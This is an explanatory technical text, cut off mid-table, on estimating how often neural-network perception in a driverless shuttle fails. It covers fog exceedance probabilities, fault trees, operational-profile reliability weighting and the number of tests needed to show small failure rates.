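Long-term visibility records from weather services are the obvious source of data on fog. The weather station may be on a dry hill while the shuttle crosses a river, so the manufacturer should also put a visibility sensor on the route for at least one foggy season and compare its readings with the station's.

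For vehicle electronics, engineers already collect such data in mission profiles. *Reasoning-Supported Robustness Validation of Automotive E/E Components* (Novacek, Viehl and colleagues, 2017) explains that a mission profile is a simplified description of the conditions a component will meet during its whole life. A temperature profile, for example, lists temperature ranges and the percentage that falls in each. Temperature matters because, above 100 °C, a high current density can damage conductors by moving their metal atoms. Engineers use mission profiles in robustness validation, which has to show that a component works with a sufficient margin under specified conditions.

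A similar profile for the shuttle's network in the original town centre might look like this:

| Fog on the demand | Share of demands | Average miss rate | Contribution to P(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 units | 98.8% | 0.00085 | 0.0008 |
| 10 to 20 units | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.0012 |
| Over 20 units | 0.8% | 1 | 0.0080 |

A profile is easy to misuse if nobody knows where its numbers came from. Novacek and colleagues note that the file format for mission profiles had no place to record the context of the data, such as the weather during the measurements. They also suggest that a car for long business trips and a family car may need different profiles.

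Mission profiles for electronics usually describe how long each condition lasts, because heat and vibration wear a part out for as long as it is exposed to them. The network doesn't wear out, and it can miss a pedestrian only when there is one. Its profile therefore has to describe the fog at each demand, meaning each time there is a pedestrian to detect. Suppose the shuttle runs 16 hours a day and 40 per cent of its demands come between seven and nine in the morning, when children walk to school. Suppose also that fog exceeds 10 units during 3 per cent of these morning hours and never at other times.

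- Share of driving time: 2/16 × 0.03 = 0.00375
- Share of demands: 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012

Using driving time would make the exceedance probability about three times too low. In general, the two are related by

P(T > r on a demand) = P(T > r while driving) × (demands per hour when T > r) / (demands per hour overall)

The ratio can also be below 1, for instance on a seaside promenade that people avoid in fog. To estimate it, the operator needs a log of the visibility each time someone steps in front of a shuttle. The shuttle's own detections are a poor source for this log because the network misses most people in thick fog, so the log would contain hardly any demands in those conditions. Independent roadside cameras or people counting pedestrians would avoid this error if they can still see in the fog.

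Errors in the distribution have the largest effect far out in its tail. If the mean intensity in the lake town were 1.2 units instead of 1, the exceedance probability would be e^(−10/1.2), or 0.00024. A 20 per cent increase in the mean makes exceedance about five times as likely. With a threshold of 20 units, the same increase would make it 28 times as likely.

The choice of distribution matters even when the mean is right. A log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the exponential one gives similar intensities on most demands. Its median is 0.71 units, compared with 0.69 for the exponential, and the intensity exceeded on 5 per cent of demands is 2.8 units, compared with 3.0. But its probability of exceeding 10 units is 0.0007, 16 times the exponential figure. A good fit to ordinary fog is therefore little evidence that a distribution correctly estimates how often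 fog is thick enough to exceed the threshold.

The effect on the result depends on the route. With the higher mean, the bound for the lake town rises only from 0.00105 to 0.00124, because most of the bound comes from the allowed rate a. In the original town centre, nearly all of the bound comes from conditions exceeding the threshold, so any error in the fog data changes the fault tree's input by almost the same proportion.

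### A framework without a threshold

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed way of estimating risk from road conditions. BMW used the framework to develop its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away from the road. The numbers in the paper illustrate the method and don't describe the real car.

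In the main example, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. Camera, radar and lidar each look for it with their own neural network, and the car brakes if at least two of the three channels report it. The analysis has six steps:

1. Screen the conditions. Specialists list everything that might affect how early a channel detects the obstacle. They test these factors on a track and keep those that make a difference.
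2. Draw the dependencies as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities directly influence which others.
3. Fit a probability distribution to each condition, mostly with data from customers' cars.
4. Model the performance of each channel. It can miss the obstacle completely, which gets a probability per demand, or detect it at a distance that depends on the conditions and on chance.
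5. Simulate. A computer draws random conditions, calculates whether and how fast the car hits the obstacle, and averages the resulting probability of injury.
6. Find out which inputs have the most influence on the result, and improve the design or the data there.

In formula form, the fifth step calculates

P(injury) = ∫ P(injury given x) f(x) dx

where x stands for the circumstances of the collision. Like the formula for P(N), this is an average weighted by how often each case occurs. With 100,000 random samples, the example gives a probability of 0.000056 for an injury of at least the second of three severity levels. The car meets such an obstacle 0.02 times an hour, so the rate is about 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. That is roughly ten times the example's budget, so the design has to change.

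Werling and colleagues avoid dividing detections into passes and failures by a distance limit, because a detection just inside the limit would count as a total failure even though the car could still brake and hit the obstacle more slowly or not at all. They consider fault trees useful early in development but often too coarse later, because each event in them either happens or doesn't. The shuttle's analysis has this weakness, since it treats a report that comes slightly too late as no report, which makes the result more cautious than necessary.

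The estimate for complete misses also uses no robustness threshold. In the example, engineers re-enact the scene 1,000 times on a test track, each time with conditions drawn at random from the distribution fitted to the fleet data. The three channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. After a correction that prevents an estimate of zero, their estimated failure probabilities are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is 0.000011.

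Because the test conditions already follow the distribution on the road, the share of misses estimates the whole integral directly. But engineers would have to repeat or reweight the tests for every new route, whereas with a threshold they only have to calculate a new exceedance probability. Random draws also contain few rare conditions. For example, 1,000 scenes drawn from the lake town's weather would most likely include none with fog above 10 units.

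The example also assumes that the car detects extreme weather and hands over to the driver or stops, so such weather rarely coincides with an obstacle during automated driving. The shuttle has no driver, but its operator could keep it in the depot whenever a sensor reports more than 10 units of fog. If the sensor fails to detect such fog 5 per cent of the time, the exceedance probability in the original town centre falls from 0.012 to 0.0006. The bound is then about 0.0016, which is within the network's budget of 0.0021.

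### Rain at night

Fog is only one of the threats on the route. If each threat has its own threshold, the simplest bound adds their exceedance probabilities:

P(N) ≤ a + P(T₁ > r₁) + P(T₂ > r₂) + …

Suppose that, besides the 0.0006 for fog, the sun is low enough to blind the camera on 0.0003 of demands and the lens has too many water drops on 0.0001. With a = 0.001, the total is 0.002, which still fits the budget. The threats don't have to be independent. If two of them exceed their thresholds on the same demand, the sum counts that demand twice, so the result is slightly too high.

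An analyst can avoid double counting by splitting the cases so that they don't overlap. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use one branch for when only missed detections exceed their limit, one for when only speed errors do, and one for when both do.

Neither method counts failures that occur when every threat is below its threshold. Suppose the shuttle's network detects people reliably in moderate rain by day and on dry nights. At night in moderate rain, however, headlights reflect off the wet road, and the network misses 20 per cent of pedestrians. If 15 per cent of demands come at night and 10 per cent come in moderate rain, independently of each other, the combination occurs on 1.5 per cent of demands and adds 0.015 × 0.2 = 0.003 to P(N), which is more than the entire budget. The sum above omits this contribution because neither the rain nor the darkness exceeds its threshold.

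The allowed rate a does not necessarily hold wherever all threats are below their separate thresholds, so engineers have to test whether it does. Werling and colleagues show how easily a test can miss a combination of threats. They consider four factors that might affect the detection distance: the obstacle's offset from the car's path, the obstacle's angle, the car's speed and the rain. Each has a low and a high level. A team first sets all four to low, then raises one factor at a time. It repeats each of the five settings 20 times, and the results of these 100 experiments suggest that only the offset and the speed matter.

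The team then tests all 16 combinations six times each. These 96 experiments reveal that the angle matters as well, and that its effect depends on the speed. Werling and colleagues generated the data themselves from the formula

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + random noise

where x₁ is the offset, x₂ the angle and x₃ the speed, each −1 when low and +1 when high. At low speed, the two terms with x₂ become −2x₂ + 2x₂ and cancel out. At high speed they add up to −4x₂, so turning the obstacle lowers y by 8. The first series of tests changed the angle only at low speed, where it has no effect at all.

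If the shuttle's engineers had tested four threats in this way, a quarter of the 96 experiments would have combined rain with darkness. With a miss rate of 20 per cent, the chance of seeing no miss in those 24 runs is only about 0.5 per cent. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, the runs would probably show no miss, but because the combination occurs on 1.5 per cent of demands, it would add only 0.00015 to P(N).

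With many threats, engineers can test only a selection of the combinations. Werling and colleagues justify this by citing experience that a few factors and pairs of factors usually account for most of the variation in a system, so most effects that need three or more factors are negligible. This is a reasonable basis for predicting an average detection distance, but a weaker one for estimating a miss rate of 0.001, because rare misses may be the cases in which several mild problems coincide, such as rain at night with a dirty lens and a pedestrian in black.

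For combinations of threats, the engineers also need the joint distribution. The 1.5 per cent for rain at night is right only if rain is as common at night as by day. Rain also makes the road slippery. Werling and colleagues note that treating rain and road grip as independent can make the risk look too low, because late detections tend to happen when the car needs the longest distance to stop. With enough fleet data, they model each condition separately and join the distributions with a copula, a function that describes how strongly the conditions occur together. They use a Gaussian copula, which treats very extreme values as almost independent even if ordinary values are correlated, so it may understate how often two rare conditions coincide.

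### Robustness and safety analysis in two French projects

Two French projects aimed to connect tests of AI in vehicles with safety analysis. The research institute IRT SystemX led one of them, EPI, with the safety consultancy Apsys (part of Airbus), Expleo, Naval Group and PSA (now part of Stellantis) as partners. According to IRT SystemX, EPI aimed to measure the performance of AI systems that make decisions, improve these systems with a mixture of real and simulated data, and assess how well tests cover the relevant situations.

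IRT SystemX's *EPI project* (2023) describes a method for which the partners filed a patent application. The method generates driving scenarios for tests by combining reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with the vehicle's safety constraints. IRT SystemX considers it an advantage that the method needs no field data, because hardly any exist. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but estimating how often a dangerous scenario occurs requires field data, so the method alone can't supply the probability of exceeding the threshold.

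IRT SystemX's *Evaluating the robustness of driving models for the autonomous vehicle* (2025) presents the demonstrator Robust AI. It uses simulation and formal methods to test a driving program trained by reinforcement learning. Stellantis reports progress in making such programs more robust by attacking them during training, but considers formal verification an open question. The announcement contains no failure probabilities.

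The other project, PRISSMA, ran from 2021 to 2024 and drew up recommendations for testing and auditing automated vehicles that use AI. Its documents are more explicit about the missing link. In *Final Report on the Impact of AI in System Engineering Choices*, Gava describes how aircraft engineers use fault trees to derive a failure limit for each part from the limit for a catastrophe. According to Gava, engineers can't yet do the same for AI. There is no standard measure of reliability for AI software, and engineers can't calculate a system's reliability from figures for its AI components the way they can from the average time between failures of hardware components.

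Gava reports one attempt to close the gap, a proposal by the French defence procurement agency DGA. Analysts identify how an AI component could contribute to each hazard, then rate the hazard on a five-level scale that combines its severity with how well the user could control the situation. Each level requires minimum scores on suitable measures of the AI's performance, but the proposal leaves those scores to future research. Even with the scores, the method would capture less than a fault tree, because it ignores that a radar channel may detect what the network misses.

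Hussain, Caritey and colleagues, in *Integration of AI Specifications into Design Standards*, turn some of these ideas into requirements for driverless shuttles. A manufacturer would have to:

- document how AI components could cause dangerous events
- show how the hazard analysis allocates performance to the AI, and justify that allocation
- publish and justify indicators of the AI's performance, with robustness as one example
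- use simulations to find the factors with the most influence
- detect conditions that shorten the detection range and compensate for them, for instance by slowing down

The shuttle's failure budget would fit the second requirement, and its robustness threshold would fit the third. None of the five requirements covers how a manufacturer should turn a robustness score into a failure probability. For that, the list would also have to include an estimate of how often conditions on the route are worse than those the AI can handle.

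The project's guidance on evidence for approval doesn't fill this gap. Marliere, Habib and colleagues state in *Evidence to Be Provided on the Development Process* that no overall method yet exists for demonstrating the safety of AI-based systems. They emphasise coverage, meaning that manufacturers must justify which scenarios, weather conditions and ranges of values they test. Good coverage helps in estimating the failure curve, but not the exceedance probability. A test series that covered every fog level from 0 to 20 units would be equally complete for the lake town and the harbour, where the exceedance probabilities are very different.

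### Threats nobody listed

The shuttle may also encounter a person in a carnival costume or steam from a manhole. If the engineers didn't think of these conditions, the sum of exceedance probabilities doesn't include them.

Operating data give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose the operator sorts 20,000 demands by their most unusual condition and finds six conditions that occurred exactly once. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next demand brings a condition not yet seen is then about 6/20,000, or 0.0003. If the network failed in all such cases, P(N) would rise by that amount. The total for fog, low sun and water drops was 0.002, so the new total of 0.0023 would exceed the network's budget of 0.0021.

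The estimate depends on how finely the operator sorts conditions, since the operator could count "unusual clothing" as one condition or count each costume separately. It also relies on the future resembling the logged period, and a new fashion or a new kind of scooter could bring many unfamiliar demands at once.

Gava recommends against sensors that deliver only the output of an AI, because the log may then omit the condition that triggered a failure. An entry of "no person detected", for example, would not reveal the steam. Gava also suggests considering recordings from roadside cameras, because a vehicle that overlooks a person may not detect that it has nearly caused an accident. The manufacturer would add the scenario to a catalogue only after an accident or near-accident, when somebody has already been in danger, and would then show that the vehicle is safe when the same conditions recur.

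### Deliberate attacks

Event N excludes deliberate attacks, which have no natural frequency. The thickness of fog doesn't depend on the network's 10-unit threshold, but an attacker who learns the threshold will choose a disturbance beyond it. The distribution of T then depends on r, so the formula P(T > r) no longer applies.

Past incidents are also a poor guide to how often attacks will happen. If someone publishes a sticker pattern that makes the network overlook people, attacks may go from none to many within days, and every shuttle with the same network is vulnerable. An analyst can still put "attack" in the fault tree to see which channels it would disable. Any probability assigned to it would be a guess about people's intentions, and more weather data or robustness tests wouldn't improve that guess.

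## Weighting local robustness by the inputs met in operation

A robustness threshold belongs to one threat, so engineers have to name every threat in advance and find a scale for it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, start from the inputs instead. Their reliability assessment model has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells.
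2. Estimate what share of the inputs in operation falls into each cell.
3. Estimate what share of each cell the network misclassifies.
4. Multiply the two shares for each cell and add up the products.

As a formula:

λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + … + Opₘ × λₘ

Here λ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input, Opᵢ is the share of operational inputs in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of cell i that the network misclassifies. The sum approximates the integral for P(N), with a misclassified input in place of a failed demand. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) develops the method further and tries it on two vehicles.

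The method works for any trained or programmed classifier, and it is easiest to follow with few inputs. Suppose the shuttle's radar software recognises people by two numbers, the strength of a reflection and the speed of the object. Three coarse cells cover all pedestrians:

| Cell | Share of demands | Share misclassified | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reflection, walking | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.005 ± 0.001 | 0.0045 |
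| Weak reflection, walking | 0.08 ± 0.008 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.0080 |
| Weak reflection, standing still | 0.02 ± 0.004 | 0.375 ± 0.05 | 0.0075 |

The total is 0.02, which is the radar channel's failure probability in the fault tree, excluding broken parts. A plain average of the three failure rates would be 0.16, eight times too high, because it would give people standing still the same weight as people walking.

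### Cells, labels and local tests

Real cells have to be much smaller, so that each contains inputs with only one correct answer. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that images of different classes in a collection always differ by at least some distance 2r, measured as the largest difference in any single pixel. They estimate r from the labelled data and make the cells smaller than r.

The correct answer for a cell depends on the data in it:

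- If all its data have the same label, the cell gets that label.
- If its data have different labels, the cell lies on a boundary and counts as always misclassified.
- If it has no data, the engineers draw random inputs from the cell, and the network's most common answer becomes the label.

The rule for empty cells assumes that the network does better than guessing in every cell. If the network mistakes nearly every person in a cell for background, the vote makes "background" the correct answer, and the estimated failure rate drops almost to zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label such regions, though someone would have to find those regions first.

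To estimate λᵢ, the engineers draw random inputs from the cell, treating all as equally likely, and count the errors. If errors are rare, they can use adaptive multi-level splitting or another suitable method. The guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) lists an alternative that uses the network's gradients, which describe how its output responds to small changes in the input.

They estimate Opᵢ, the share of inputs in operation that fall in cell i, by kernel density estimation. This method places a small bell curve on each recorded input and averages the curves. The height of the average at the cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's size, gives the estimate. Repeating the estimate on random resamples of the data shows how uncertain it is.

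### How the uncertainty adds up

The figures after ± in the radar table are standard errors. With V for the variance, which is the square of the standard error, each cell contributes

λᵢ² × V(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ² × V(λᵢ) + V(Opᵢ) × V(λᵢ)

to the variance of the total. The three contributions add up to 0.0000054, so the standard error of the total is 0.0023. An upper bound with 97.5 per cent confidence is then 0.02 + 1.96 × 0.0023, or about 0.0245. People standing still make up 2 per cent of demands but contribute about 60 per cent of the variance, so a better estimate for them would help most.

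Adding the variances is correct only if the errors in all these estimates are independent. Zhao and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify in practice. They made it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, and they consider the result a useful first approximation.

The assumption that errors are independent matters more as the number of cells grows. The main example in both papers has 62,500 cells. If the cells were equally important and their errors independent, the errors would largely cancel, and the relative error of the total would be 250 times smaller than that of a single cell. But each cell is 0.004 wide and the bell curves have a width of 0.2, so one curve spreads over dozens of cells in each direction, and neighbouring cells have almost the same error in their density. These errors do not cancel, so the calculated uncertainty is much too small.

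### Points in a square

The main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility that closely resembles the one Braband and Schäbe left open. The points lie in a square, and engineers have to state an upper bound on their classifier's probability of error. Zhao and colleagues applied their method to this set and to two others that they generated, one sparse and one dense:

| Data set | Error rate on test points | Plain average over cells | Weighted estimate |
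|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the Siemens challenge, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, which runs through the part of the square where inputs are most frequent.

The method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, their error rate estimates λ directly, without cells. The weighted estimate is lower than this error rate by a factor of almost 4 for the Siemens challenge, 10 for the sparse set and 1.5 for the dense one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low values to the robustness of these classifiers. The rule for empty cells is a more likely cause, because the gap is widest where the data are sparsest and more of the labels come from the network itself.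 This error is dangerous in a safety analysis because it understates λ.

The published upper bounds are also inconsistent with the reported variances. For the Siemens challenge, the paper reports an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. With this variance, the paper's formula gives a bound of 0.0088. The published bound is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard error.

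### From points to images

Images have far too many cells to test. A handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard collection, has 784 pixels, and even splitting the range of each pixel in half would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore make three changes:

- A second neural network, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image to a few numbers. They use 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs.
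- They estimate the density of these numbers, which gives every image a weight.
- They turn the numbers back into images, test random changes within a fixed radius around a sample of these images, and calculate the weighted average of the failure rates.

They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it:

| Collection and training | Error rate on test images | Weighted estimate |
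|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 0.0854 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR10, adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.097 |

Adversarial training almost doubled the error rate on unaltered CIFAR10 images but cut the weighted estimate by more than two thirds. Which network is better for a vehicle depends on whether its camera images will contain random changes of this kind, and the estimate is based on the assumption that they will. The test is also slow, taking 6.74 seconds per region, or about 47 hours for the 25,000 regions for one CIFAR10 network.

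The absolute values depend heavily on how engineers set up the method. In the first version, Zhao and colleagues divided the compressed space into cells and tested those with the largest shares. This version gave an estimate of 0.037 for an MNIST network with the same training and test errors as the ordinary one in the table, which is 77 times higher than the table's estimate. When two versions differ this much on such similar networks, neither estimate is suitable for a fault tree.

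Testing only the most common cells can also raise the estimated failure probability above the network's failure budget. If these cells cover 99 per cent of operation and the engineers cautiously assume that the network always fails in the others, this adds 0.01 to the estimate, almost five times the budget for the shuttle's network.

### An underwater vehicle and its missing number

Dong and colleagues also wanted to derive the failure budget from the hazards. Their example is a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment and then docks by itself. They simulated it in a wave tank with six kinds of object that a YOLOv3 network had to recognise.

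The safety analysis began with a hazard and operability study, in which experts go through every component and data flow with guide words such as "no", "too late" or "wrong". *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the study for this vehicle, which covers three levels: the whole vehicle, the development of the network and its internal structure. On the first level, "no action" leads to an erratic path, because the current carries the vehicle away. On the second, a person who mislabels images lowers the network's accuracy. One remedy is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above a value X.

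The path from this study to the fault tree has three steps:

1. The guide word "wrong value", applied to the data that go from object detection to path planning, identifies misclassification as a cause. Possible consequences include a collision with the equipment.
2. The analysts write the cause and one consequence as a chain of events. A misclassified object leads through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance.
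3. They join such chains with gates. The misclassification becomes a basic event, and the loss of a safe distance becomes the top event.

A target for the top event would then set a limit on misclassification. Dong and colleagues propose basing the target on the performance of human divers and operators of remote-controlled vehicles, but they note a lack of data on how often these people fail. The fault tree therefore has no target, and X has no value assigned. For the shuttle's network, which has a budget of 0.0021, X would be 99.79 per cent.

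They applied the reliability method to the vehicle's images, compressing 196,608 values per image to 8. Adversarial training reduced the estimated probability of misclassification, although average precision fell from 0.92 to 0.85. They left out images with several objects to simplify the calculation. A real inspection will include such images, so its operational profile differs from the one used for the estimate.

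The second vehicle was a real Jackal robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training made the estimate worse here, so a developer can't assume that a more robust network is also more reliable. Average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for the one-way sign.

Both estimates cover only whether an object is classified correctly when it first appears. Locating the object, reporting it in time and tracking it from image to image would need their own measures, which Dong and colleagues leave to future work. The shuttle's event N includes late and misplaced detections, so estimating its probability would also require such measures.

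### Fog and the assumptions about images

The method tests fog only if the data include foggy images. In 10 units of fog, a black coat 12 metres away against white fog becomes lighter by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the tests for the underwater vehicle changed each pixel by at most 0.06. Testing random changes around a clear image therefore gives little information about fog, so foggy images need their own regions.

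Fog also undermines the assumption that images with different labels are far apart. In 20 units of fog, a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps 9 per cent of their contrast. Images with and without the pedestrian then differ by at most 0.09 in any pixel, so both fit into one region with a radius of 0.06. Dong and colleagues recommend estimating the minimum distance again as labelled data accumulate, which would keep shrinking the cells as more fog images arrive.

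Training data rarely match the operational profile, because developers collect them in a balanced way. Dong and colleagues reply that engineers can estimate the density from a separate set of unlabelled images. Engineers can take these from earlier products or simulations, give them different weights and update the density during operation. These measures are sensible, but images recorded in summer would still give dense fog almost no weight. To correct this, engineers would need the same weather records as for the threshold method.

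Later work on language models illustrates how much these weights can change an estimate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) extends reliability assessment by operational profile to these models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that, in the 2025 paper's evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. The expected score is 87 per cent if nine tasks in ten resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, and 59 per cent if the proportions are reversed.

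Compression may discard information that the weighting needs. In the underwater images, the autoencoder preserved the objects and blurred the background. If it treated fog as background, a foggy image and a clear one would have almost the same compressed numbers and get the same weight. Zhao and colleagues point out that compression also doesn't reduce the number of cells to test, since the random changes apply to the full image.

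The definition of λ assumes that successive inputs are independent, but successive images from a moving camera are correlated. Dong and colleagues count only the image in which an object first appears. This removes most of the repetition, but images of two pedestrians who appear within a minute of each other can still be correlated, for example because both were taken in the same fog.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence "only approximate, at best" for such data. They study a monitor that allows or stops a planned manoeuvre. In their invented log, six successive decisions fall within about half a second, while the distance to an object shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. They recommend calculating how much a reliability claim would change if the decisions were not independent.

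Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with logs that record failures without their type. They show that even cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The 50,000 decisions in the example include two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only "four failures", the number of misses could be anything from zero to four. The shuttle's log has to distinguish the two types in any case, because they belong in different fault trees.

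### Learned controllers and the level of disturbance

When a neural network steers a vehicle instead of classifying images, a single wrong output may do no harm if the next ones correct it. Dong, Zhao and Huang therefore study whole journeys in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. They use a small Turtlebot robot that drives around obstacles under the control of a network trained by trial and error, while random noise disturbs its distance sensor.

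They describe each journey using a few risk levels based on the distance to the nearest obstacle: more than 3 metres, 2 to 3 metres, 1 to 2 metres, and so on up to a crash. They then count how often the robot moves from one level to another. Dividing each count by the total for the starting level gives the probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A program called PRISM uses the chain to calculate how likely the robot is to finish without a crash.

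A chain with invented numbers and only three states, "safe", "close" and "crash", shows the principle. Journeys last 100 steps on average:

| Per step | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| From safe to close | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| From close back to safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From close to crash | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Crash during the journey** | **0.0357** | **0.1232** |

Doubling two of the probabilities makes a crash more than three times as likely, because the robot gets close to obstacles more often and is more likely to crash when it does. Each noise level gives one point on a failure curve for the controller. If the noise is strong on one journey in ten, the overall probability of a crash is 0.9 × 0.0357 + 0.1 × 0.1232, or about 0.0445. This can go into a fault tree as a probability per journey.

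In the Turtlebot experiments, the results hardly changed once the chain was based on 300 or more journeys. Standard training did not improve the safety measures, and the paper concludes that developers need to train for them explicitly.

The chain has two weaknesses. It puts a robot 1.5 metres from a wall in the same state whether the robot is driving towards the wall or away from it, although the danger is very different. And if no journey in the sample includes a crash, the simple formula gives a crash probability of zero. The paper mentions other estimators and expert knowledge as possible remedies.

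*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) stays closer to the original cells, but each cell is now a small set of starting positions for the BlueROV2. A program calculates a band that contains every path from these positions. If the band touches no obstacle, no start in the cell can lead to a crash. Weighting the cells by how often journeys start in them gives the probability of a crash per journey. Separate journeys are also easier to treat as independent than successive images.

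### Cells or thresholds

The two methods need different information:

| | Threshold | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | A named threat with a physical scale | A distance that separates the classes |
| Data from operation | The threat's intensity on each demand | Enough inputs to estimate their density |
| Tests | Labelled scenes at each intensity | Random changes around many inputs |
| Main gap | Threats and combinations that nobody listed | Regions without labelled data |

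Cells are practical for classifiers with few inputs and plenty of operating data, such as the shuttle's radar software. Dong and colleagues also tested a hospital tool with 11 inputs, and their estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. For camera images, a threshold is easier to justify if a few measurable conditions cause most of the failures.

The threshold bound is the same sum with two cells, one for fog up to the threshold and one for thicker fog. The shuttle's engineers could use more cells without going down to the level of pixels. Ten bands of fog, three levels of light and three degrees of concealment make 90 cells. The engineers would estimate each cell's share from weather records and roadside cameras, and its failure rate from labelled scenes. Combinations such as fog at night would have their own cells, though the engineers would still have to think of which conditions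 to include.

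## How much evidence a small probability needs

Engineers need failure rates from tests whether they use a threshold or 90 cells, and establishing a small rate takes many tests. If the network has passed every test so far, its measured failure rate is zero. That doesn't justify entering zero in the fault tree, so the engineers need to know how high the true rate could still be.

### Three divided by the number of tests

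Let p be the probability that the network fails in any one test, and let the tests be independent. The network then passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers look for the value of p at which this probability is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. If the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, the chance of n tests without a failure would be less than 5 per cent. Statisticians describe this as 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same rule holds if n is the number of hours driven and p is the failure rate per hour.

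| Claim about the shuttle | Evidence without a single failure |
|---|---|
| In 10 units of fog, the network misses at most 0.001 of pedestrians | 3,000 scenes |
| On the route as a whole, it misses at most 0.0021 | 1,400 demands |
| Both channels miss at most 0.000005 | 600,000 demands |
| The shuttle hits at most 10⁻⁷ pedestrians per hour | 30 million hours |

Digitally added fog makes the testing in the first row practical. The testing in the last row would take 1,000 shuttles running 16 hours a day about five years.

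*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) does this calculation for New York's medallion taxis, which drive about 941 million miles a year. In 2015 they had seven crashes with a death or serious injury, or one per 134 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 401 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its crash rate is no higher. The human benchmark is also uncertain because it rests on only seven crashes, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one crash per 65 million miles to one per 335 million.

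### Good networks that fail the test

A network with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 would pass 3,000 tests without a miss only 5 per cent of the time. That protects pedestrians, but the test also often rejects better networks. A network with half that failure rate would pass only 22 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a network needs a failure rate of about 0.000017, almost 60 times lower than the rate it has to demonstrate.

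Engineers can make the test fairer by allowing a few misses and testing more scenes. Each row in this table supports the same claim, a failure rate below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence:

| Misses allowed | Scenes needed | Chance that a network with a rate of 0.0005 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

They have to choose a row before they start. If they begin with the first row and move down whenever they get more misses than the current row allows, a bad network has several chances to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95 per cent.

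The failure curve of the shuttle's network has this problem. Its value of 0.001 at 10 units came from ten misses in 10,000 scenes, which gives an upper limit of 0.0017 at 95 per cent confidence. The engineers should therefore use 0.0017 as the allowed rate a, which raises the bound for the lake town from 0.00105 to about 0.0017. The new bound is still within the network's budget of 0.0021 if both channels get the same budget.

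### What a Bayesian estimate changes

A claim that passes a test at 95 per cent confidence can have a probability of being true well below 95 per cent. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with 100 sensors, of which 20 meet the target. If half of the good sensors and 5 per cent of the bad ones pass the test, the manufacturer releases ten good sensors and four bad ones. Almost 30 per cent of the released sensors miss the target, although all of them passed at 95 per cent confidence.

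Berk and colleagues propose calculating the probability of the claim directly. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the engineers believe about the error rate before the test, and updates it with the results. They use a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a′ and b′. After a test of t hours with x errors, the new parameters are

a″ = a′ + x and b″ = b′ + t

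and the best estimate of the rate is a″ / b″. Roughly speaking, b′ is the number of test hours that the engineers credit to the sensor in advance. The amount of driving needed to conclude, with 95 per cent probability, that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour depends on the prior:

| Prior | Error-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| a′ = 0.5, b′ = 0 (Jeffreys' prior) | 19.2 million |
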